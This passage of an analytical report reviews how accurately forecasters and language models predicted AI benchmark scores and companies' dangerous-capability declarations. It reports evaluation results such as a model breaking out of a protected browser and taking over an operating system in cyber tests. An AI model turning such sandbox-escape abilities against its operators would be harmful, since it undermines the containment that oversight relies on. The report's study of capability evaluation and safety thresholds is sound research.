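Forecasters' rankings also depended on when they answered. AI Futures Project counted 138 scored forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of its staff, ranked 41st overall but eighth among the early group.

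The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third. She submitted her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced, and later reviewed them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She underestimated progress on FrontierMath but overestimated it on nearly every other benchmark. The ranking also covered questions about risk levels, revenue and public opinion, so her high rank does not show that her benchmark forecasts were unbiased.

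Respondents' written explanations account for some of the errors, including the one on Cybench discussed earlier. On OSWorld, people with low forecasts doubted that language models could handle images and text together. Epoch AI thinks this worry is overstated, because a system can complete much of the benchmark without using the graphical interface. People with high forecasts saw the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that more effort would solve.

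Reasonable arguments also led to forecasts that were too high. Epoch AI's review describes its writer's earlier forecast that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025 and could plausibly reach 75%. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could handle both levels would score about 75%. In practice, these levels did not cleanly separate the problems that AI systems could solve from those they couldn't.

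### The same forecasts as passes and fails

Binksmith and colleagues asked for scores on these benchmarks, not for probabilities of reaching a threshold. But if the median forecast is above a threshold, at least half of the respondents expected a score that would pass.

| Threshold | Median forecast | Group leaned towards | Best score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, at least 60% | 62% | Yes | 82% | Yes |
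| Cybench, at least 80% | 62% | No | 82% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified, at least 80% | 88% | Yes | 80.9% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified, at least 85% | 88% | Yes | 80.9% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified, at least 90% | 88% | No | 80.9% | No |

The group favored the wrong outcome, pass or fail, only when the threshold fell between its forecast and the result. Of the 100 whole-number thresholds from 1% to 100%, 20 fell in that gap for Cybench, 12 for OSWorld, 8 for SWE-bench Verified and none for FrontierMath. A reviewer who picked one threshold per benchmark after seeing the results could still make the group right on all five benchmarks or wrong on all five. For FrontierMath, where the forecast was off by 0.7 points, a threshold of 40.5% would make the group wrong.

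The Cybench result also depends on the rules. In the run that settled the question, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 of the 40 tasks, and it solved 32, or 82%. If the missing task counted as a failure, the score would be exactly 80%, which would still pass a threshold of "at least 80%" but fail one of "above 80%".

### Longer horizons and other groups

Other groups predicted much slower progress than occurred. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on particular risks. The institute scored their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

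Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the institute's summary, reports that language models did significantly better than expected on three benchmarks: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Despite their good records on other subjects, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

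The institute's current panel has also underestimated progress on several questions. In summer 2025, 23% of its experts and 6% of its public respondents expected AI systems to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, had predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel.

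Some of the rise on FrontierMath may have come from Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark in June 2026. But the best score was already 40.7% at the end of 2025, higher than Todd had forecast for the end of 2026.

Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, were also too low. Todd predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast among experts, superforecasters and the public. By his account, AI systems had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

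The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd writes that a system had already reached three hours in April. This seems to conflict with the institute's figure of 1.5 hours on 20 April, but Todd may be dating the result by when the model came out, not when METR published its measurement. If so, the experts made their forecasts just before news that would have changed their estimates. Todd predicted six hours and considers that forecast on track.

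Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. Benchmark progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also underestimated what small gains at low scores implied about future progress. A rise from 2% to 4% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.8). Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect the next gain to be about two points as well.

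His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress may be too strong, because he published it in October 2026, when many of the forecasts he discusses still had more than two months to run. As explained earlier, reviews before the deadline favour forecasters who expect fast progress. The timing can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but it could make such errors seem more common than they are.

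### Why some groups came closer

Within the 2025 survey, expecting faster AI progress made little difference to accuracy. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but they did slightly worse than those who expected this later, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The respondents as a group expected unusually fast progress, but this may not be why they did better.

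The forecast horizon probably matters more. Ho and colleagues estimated two rates of progress, 0.35 and 0.69 units a year. If progress followed the faster rate, a forecaster who assumed the slower one would be 0.34 units too low after one year and about 1 unit too low after three. The 2025 survey covered only about a year, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament had to predict up to three years of progress, including the change of pace.

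Forecast horizon can't explain everything, because in August 2025 Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the survey's respondents had expected for the end of 2025. The respondents had less recent evidence, but most of them answered just after o3's jump from 2% to 24%, and the organisers gave them OpenAI's score as a starting point rather than Epoch AI's lower one. A forecaster who started from the lower score or treated the jump as a one-off would have predicted less progress.

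The choice of benchmark can also determine whether a group of forecasters seems to underestimate progress. When scores are already near a benchmark's maximum, a forecast can't be much too low. In 2025, a group would have seemed too optimistic if tested only on SWE-bench Verified and too cautious if tested only on Cybench.

Forecasters of research breakthroughs have no earlier scores to extrapolate from. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd himself gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. In September 2026, an AI system appeared to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof. Todd had expected a larger gap between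 solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

Leaders of AI companies did best in Todd's review. He judges that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. They know about unreleased systems, which should help, but they also benefit when investors and customers expect fast progress. Their good record over 18 months may partly reflect a bias toward predicting fast progress during a period when progress was fast.

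### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest, which ran the 2025 survey, repeated it for 2026 with the AI Futures Project. Respondents had until 25 January to predict benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and uplift (how much AI helps people do their work). Their forecasts run to the end of the year, so we can't fairly compare the high and low ones until then.

Cotra forecast that AI systems would score about 80% on the main FrontierMath set by the end of 2026, but they had passed that by the summer. She based this number on a forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169. She said an index score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, then lowered her forecast to about 80% because she expected progress to slow as scores neared the maximum.

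Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th percentile was too high for METR to measure accurately. The longest reported horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours well. Her forecast is therefore partly about how fast METR can extend its tests, and the best reported result could fall short of 24 hours even if a system has passed that level.

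### Can AI systems predict such results?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six language models on CUSP, a set of questions about 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. About a quarter of the advances were in AI. Depending on the question, models had to say whether an advance would happen by a certain date, choose the method that would make it possible, propose a method, or predict when the result would appear.

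The models were good at choosing methods. GPT-5.4 picked the right one of four options 79% of the time on advances that came after its training data ended. But the six models were right only 45% to 53% of the time on yes-or-no questions about such advances, while always answering No would have been right 57% of the time.

The researchers wrote 2,755 questions about results scientists had achieved, where the correct answer is Yes, and 3,656 altered versions, where it is No, so always answering No scores 57%. An altered version might raise a number or add a condition that the original result did not meet. If both kinds of question count equally, always answering No scores 50%, and the models score between 48% and 52% across the whole collection.

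| Model | Answered Yes to real results | Answered Yes to altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS | 18% | 22% |

The models differed greatly in how often they answered Yes, but none could distinguish the real results from the altered ones. They were also overconfident. GPT-5.4's stated confidence in its yes-or-no answers averaged 70%, but half of those answers were wrong.

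This was less clearly a failure to predict the future, because GPT-5.4 did no better on results published before its training data ended, which it could have read about. Even with unrestricted web access, which let it look up the answers, it got only 60% of a sample of the questions right. In one example, it found the right paper but overlooked a condition about particle size that the researchers had added. The test therefore partly measures how carefully a model checks details.

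Some of the "No" answers may also be wrong. The checkers only required that a paper's abstract not support the altered claim. When a paper reported shielding of 70 decibels and the question asked about 75, they didn't have to show that no other laboratory had reached 75. Benchmark questions are easier to settle because a leaderboard lists the best score.

CUSP includes questions about 59 results from benchmark leaderboards, along with altered versions that use a higher threshold. One altered question was whether an AI system would score at least 90% on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing computer code, by June 2025. GPT-5.4, with unrestricted web search, found scores of about 85% and answered Yes because it predicted rapid progress, but no system had reached 90%. The answer might have been reasonable as a forecast, but June 2025 had already passed when the model gave it.

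On questions about AI benchmarks, the six models were right 64% of the time on average, with a range of 58% to 72%. This was the highest average of any area of AI that the researchers list, but each model answered only about 59 such questions, and the top score among many small categories will be partly due to luck. The wording of the questions may also have helped the models. One question is about the date when a system will reach 21.60% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and such a precise number suggests that it came from a published result.

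All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. But CUSP contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, so even a well-calibrated model could appear to predict dates that are too late. For example, if a model correctly gave each of 100 advances an even chance of happening by then, CUSP would include only the half or so that did, and the model's median forecast would be too late for all of them. Llama's smaller error is also partly due to its tendency to predict dates around mid-2025, near the middle of the period when its test events occurred.

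People were more accurate than GPT-4o at forecasting 100 AI advances. Given the same background material, they answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for the model, and the dates they predicted were closer. However, many of the events had already happened when the participants took the test. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, but they could still use what they knew about the general pace of AI since GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The comparison also didn't include newer models.

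### Why tournament results look better

AI systems have done much better in general forecasting tournaments. In Metaculus' tournament for the second quarter of 2025, 54 developers entered programs that answered 348 questions, and professional forecasters answered 96 of the same questions. As the previous section described, the professionals were clearly ahead in that tournament, but the leading programs were about level with them by spring 2026.

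These programs have advantages that the models in CUSP lacked. Their developers combine several forecasts of each event and review the programs' past reasoning to improve their instructions. The programs also give probabilities, so a 30% forecast gets partial credit if the event happens, whereas CUSP's main yes-or-no score would count it as a No. Tournament organisers also write most questions before anyone knows the answer, which avoids choosing only events that happened.

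Forecasters disagree about how close AI is to matching the best humans at forecasting. The institute behind the 2022 tournament also runs ForecastBench, which tracks how well language models predict real events. *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasts two estimates of when AI will match top forecasters: 10 to 15 years, from the statistician Nate Silver, and one or two years, from the economist Tyler Cowen. A reader objected that the benchmark compares one model's forecast with the combined forecast of many superforecasters, which is harder to match than a typical superforecaster's.

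In February 2026, the institute published superforecasters' predictions of when AI would beat them on ForecastBench. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the report's summary made the superforecasters sound more confident of being beaten than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in how soon AI beats them.

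General forecasting tournaments contain few questions about benchmark thresholds, so good results in them may not carry over to benchmark forecasts. Wu and colleagues have started a more direct test by asking six models questions about AI and science whose answers nobody yet knew. In one question, they gave the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, as 79.6% in April 2026 and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% the next month, sooner than any of the six models had predicted.

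## Can forecasters predict when a model will reach a dangerous-capability level?

A system passes a benchmark threshold when somebody reports a high enough score, but it reaches a capability level in a company's safety policy only when the company decides that it has. A forecaster therefore has to predict both what a model can do and what the company will conclude. Companies usually base their decision on several tests and on experts' opinions, and they sometimes declare a level as a precaution when the evidence is unclear.

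### What the company decides

The policies leave a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI's "High" level for biology applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met this description, but treated the model as High anyway. Anthropic likewise treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached its lower level for chemical and biological weapons because its tests could not rule this out.

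A company can also choose not to apply its policy as written. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that, taken at face value, the description of its higher biological level already fit Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. Anthropic considered this reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text. A forecaster who relied on the published policy would have wrongly expected Anthropic to declare that the level had been reached.

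A forecast about one company may be of little use for predicting another. OpenAI defines its cybersecurity levels by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its level by how much additional harm it expects, so the same model could reach one company's level and not the other's. Anthropic dropped cybersecurity from its list of thresholds in February 2026.

Forecasters also need to say whether they are predicting when a model will have an ability or when its developer will decide to treat it as having that ability. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave late 2025 as the median date for AI to provide substantial help to novices. When it was published, after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI and Anthropic were both already treating a model as having reached that level. According to the post, the models had not quite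 reached it, so the forecast was about the ability, and the companies' precautions neither confirmed nor refuted the forecast.

### A forecast in two parts

One way to handle this is to forecast the test result and the company's response separately. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of reaching a set score on the company's main test. If it does, the company declares the level 60% of the time. If it doesn't, the company still declares the level 10% of the time, because of other evidence or as a precaution. The chance of a declaration is

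0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

In this example, the chance of a declaration depends more on the company's behaviour than on the score. It rises to 55% if the chance of reaching the score increases from 70% to 90%, and to 66% if the company's rate of declaring after a high score increases from 60% to 90%.

By the same numbers, a missing declaration reveals little about whether the model reached the score. There is a 28% chance that the model reaches the score without a declaration, and a 27% chance that it misses the score and the company declares nothing. So if the company declares nothing, there is still a 51% chance that the model reached the score.

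The company might also rewrite its policy in a way that voids the question. Void questions don't count, so the forecast can stay at 45% if a rewrite is equally likely whatever the company would have decided. But a company may be more likely to rewrite a level that one of its models is about to reach. If it rewrites the level in 30% of cases where it would otherwise have declared it reached, and in 10% of cases where it would not have, the chance of Yes among the questions that get an answer falls to 39%.

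### The 2025 survey's questions on risk levels

Respondents to the 2025 survey, whose benchmark forecasts were mostly close, also predicted whether OpenAI would report a system at a higher risk level by the end of the year. The levels described each model's risk before OpenAI added safeguards. The median forecasts and the answers come from Epoch AI.

| Risk area | Change in level | Median probability | Answer | Brier score |
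|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Void | none |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The three scored medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much about forecasters' skill, especially since all three resolved Yes and answering 90% every time would have scored 0.01.

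Two of the answers came early. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the organisers' May 2025 report, attributes the autonomy result to OpenAI's o3-mini and the cybersecurity result to Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI announced both levels before it replaced its framework in April 2025.

The biological question is harder to interpret. Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, and considers that GPT-5.2 met the bar. Many respondents had focused on the other way to reach High, helping an expert develop a novel threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right to doubt that. But OpenAI was taking a precaution, and using a revised definition, when it treated GPT-5 as High. If the organisers had voided the question as originally planned, the average Brier score would have been a respectable 0.14 instead of worse than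 guessing.

Other records of the same questions provide almost no further evidence. On Metaculus, eight forecasters answered *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* and six answered *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025*. Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she "did fine" on the risk levels.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day.

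A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which includes a score. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence that Astra might be Critical as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company had rated Critical.

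The evidence included both benchmark results and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and found two unreported flaws. In the expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a protected browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

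A forecaster who correctly predicted the perfect score would still have had to guess how OpenAI would interpret it, because the definition requires success against "many" systems and OpenAI decides how many is enough.

The wording of a forecasting question would also have mattered. With a deadline of 31 August, "Will OpenAI say that it cannot rule out Critical?" would have resolved Yes, while "Will OpenAI declare a model Critical?" would have resolved No because the declaration came a day later. The earlier statement had more immediate consequences for OpenAI's own work. On 7 August, 25 days before the declaration, the company said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

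A company that doubts whether it can rule out a capability level does not always go on to declare that level. Anthropic described ruling out its higher biological level as "less clear" for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it declared the level for neither. Forecasters have only a handful of such cases for estimating how often a declaration follows expressed doubt.

### Google DeepMind's forecasts

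In the 2024 talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Google DeepMind researcher Mary Phuong said that the company had asked professional superforecasters in late 2023 when leading models would reach some of its critical capability levels. The forecasters generally expected this to happen soon, with dates of 2025 or 2027 for some levels.

Progress since then has been fast. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models went from completing apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 to completing some expert-level ones in 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. These gains make the short timelines look reasonable, but they aren't enough to score them, because Google DeepMind itself judges whether a model has reached one of its levels, and it was on the third version of its framework by September 2025.

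Google DeepMind designs its evaluations to give a warning some time before a model becomes dangerous. Phuong said that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 20% higher on most of them than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was only two or three months older. A few weeks of work on getting better results from the models then added roughly another 30%. A forecaster who looks only at new releases could therefore miss much of the progress towards a trigger.

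### Measuring how much help a model needs

When a model fails an evaluation, the developer wants to know how soon a later model will pass. Phuong argued that predicting this requires a continuous measure of partial progress, and proposed counting the bits of help a model needs to complete a task.

She described three ways to measure partial progress. Testers can split a task into smaller ones and use the model's success on the parts to estimate its chance of completing the whole. A human can help the model by picking the best of several options it suggests. If the model still can't complete the task, testers can write down a human solution and measure the probability the model assigns to it.

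Picking one of eight equally likely options for a model gives it three bits of information. If the model assigns a probability of 1/32 to the right next step, telling it the step gives it five bits. The bits add up over a task, and a model that needs b bits in total would succeed without help about 2⁻ᵇ of the time.

In the invented example below, each new model needs four fewer bits than the last.

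| Months from start | Bits of help needed | Chance of success without help | Chance of at least one success in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 2% |
| 18 | 8 | 1 in 256 | 32% |
| 24 | 4 | 1 in 16 | 99.8% |

A tester who counted only successes would probably see none for the first year. But the number of bits falls steadily from the start, and a straight-line fit projects a 50% success rate (one bit) after about 28 months.

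Phuong presented this as early work and a hope, not as a method with a record of correct forecasts. One weakness is that a written solution shows only one way to complete a task. If a model finds another, the measure overstates how much help the model needs, and the predicted date is too late.

Splitting tasks into parts can cause the same error. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a test in which Phuong and colleagues divided the task of implementing a research paper into four milestones. They ran each model ten times from a prepared starting point at each milestone, and two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all 40 runs. The researchers calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance of completing the whole task. Because neither model ever succeeded, this precise-looking figure depends heavily on assuming that the milestones are independent and that every success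 rate was equally likely beforehand.

A model that works through a task by itself may also reach each milestone in a different state from the one testers prepared. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that milestone estimates can understate success on whole tasks. The bound also covers only one attempt. If the true chance were 1 in 2,700 and attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 31% chance of succeeding at least once.

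Even a good forecast of when a test will trigger may not give the date when the ability appears. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat test results as a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. In the simplest version of their model, the chance that testers have noticed that a system is past a threshold is

1 − e^(−rg)

where g is how far the system has gone past the threshold and r is how well the tests cover that range. If r is 0.5, the chance is 39% when the system is one unit past the threshold, 63% at two units and 86% at four. The model assumes that tests never raise a false alarm, so detection can only be late. Precautionary declarations can offset some of this delay.

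### A virology threshold that came early

The most striking error in forecasts of dangerous capabilities concerns biology. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters when AI would pass various tests. One was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments.

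Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

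The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Taken literally, these answers mean that the experts should have raised their estimate fivefold when they saw o3's result, but they had imagined the threshold being reached years later, perhaps by models that were better in other ways too.

A later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found the opposite error. In the trial it describes, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. As well as the internet, a random half could use language models from summer 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 77 people predicted how many novices in each group would complete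 all three core tasks.

| Forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Superforecasters' predictions were the closest and virologists' were the furthest off, although there were too few forecasters in each group for the difference between them to be conclusive. The trial is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because only five people succeeded in one arm of the trial and four in the other.

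Forecasters expected AI to answer difficult virology questions much later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. These two results make it hard to say that forecasters simply underestimate dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's explanation for the survey's biological question, that people underestimated how much AI helps non-experts, fits the first result better than the second. To predict a company's decision, a forecaster needs to know which kind of evidence the company will rely on.

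### Defining a level by the rate of progress

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a dangerous-capability level for AI systems that speed up AI research. A model reaches it by making AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. Outsiders could check for themselves whether this has happened.

The proposal combines the companies' existing definitions. OpenAI's level requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's requires a doubling of the rate of progress. Five times the normal pace for three months produces 12 extra months of progress, and so does twice the normal pace for a year. Google DeepMind's definition specifies only a substantial acceleration, so it is compatible with either.

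To measure progress, the proposal uses the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares a company's newest leading model with one released at least three months earlier. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos Preview therefore did not reach the level, which would have required a score of about 175.

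A forecaster can treat this as an ordinary threshold on a score. Suppose that, before the release, someone had expected a gain of 16 points over those 134 days, with a standard deviation of 6. The required gain of 30 points is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so a normal curve gives a probability of about 1% of reaching it. That estimate is hard to trust because the old trend would break if AI began to automate research, and past scores contain little information about how likely that is.

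The rule also has practical problems. If each score has an error of two points, the measured ratio over three months has an error of about 0.7, so a true ratio of 4.5 could easily appear above 5. A company could delay a release to make its progress look slower. Faster progress could also come from more computing power rather than from AI doing the research, although under the proposal such a jump would be a reason for concern whatever its cause. And because the rule measures past progress, by the time a model reaches the level, progress has already been unusually fast for months.

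Definitions based on cause and effect are harder to check. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. No company is likely to try this, so someone would have to judge whether the forecast had come true.

### When a small probability is enough

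People who use these forecasts often have to decide whether to prepare for a dangerous-capability level before they know if a model will reach it. Suppose preparing costs 1 and being unprepared when a model reaches the level costs 20. If the probability that the model reaches it is p, the expected cost of not preparing is 20p, which is greater than 1 whenever p is above 5%. This assumes that preparing prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the cutoff rises to 10%.

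Under this rule, accuracy matters most for probabilities near the cutoff. The table compares two forecasters who both underestimate the probability.

| True chance | Stated chance | Increase in expected Brier score | Increase in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 8% | 2% | 0.0036 | 0.6 |

The first error is 25 times worse by Brier score, but it is harmless because both probabilities are well above 5%. The second leads someone not to prepare when they should. By the same rule, the 2025 survey's medians would have been good enough, since the lowest was 30% and anyone who followed them would have prepared for all four risks.

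The virology forecasts are less useful for this purpose, because a median date after 2030 doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought an early result was. Someone with that median could have given a 10% chance of a pass in 2025, which would justify preparing, or a 1% chance, which would not. Survey organisers should also ask for the probability that a model will reach the level within the next year.

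Users also need to choose the right event to forecast. A government that wants to defend against attacks needs the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, not the probability that the company will declare that it does. If there is an 8% chance that the model has the capability, and the company would declare it 60% of the time when the model has it and never otherwise, the chance of a declaration is only 4.8%. The government would then prepare if it used the 8% figure but not if it used the 4.8% figure.

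Checking whether small probabilities are accurate takes many cases. If 20 independent levels each had an 8% chance of being reached within a year, there would be a 19% chance that models reached none of them. If they did reach none, a forecaster who had given each level a 2% chance would seem to have been right.
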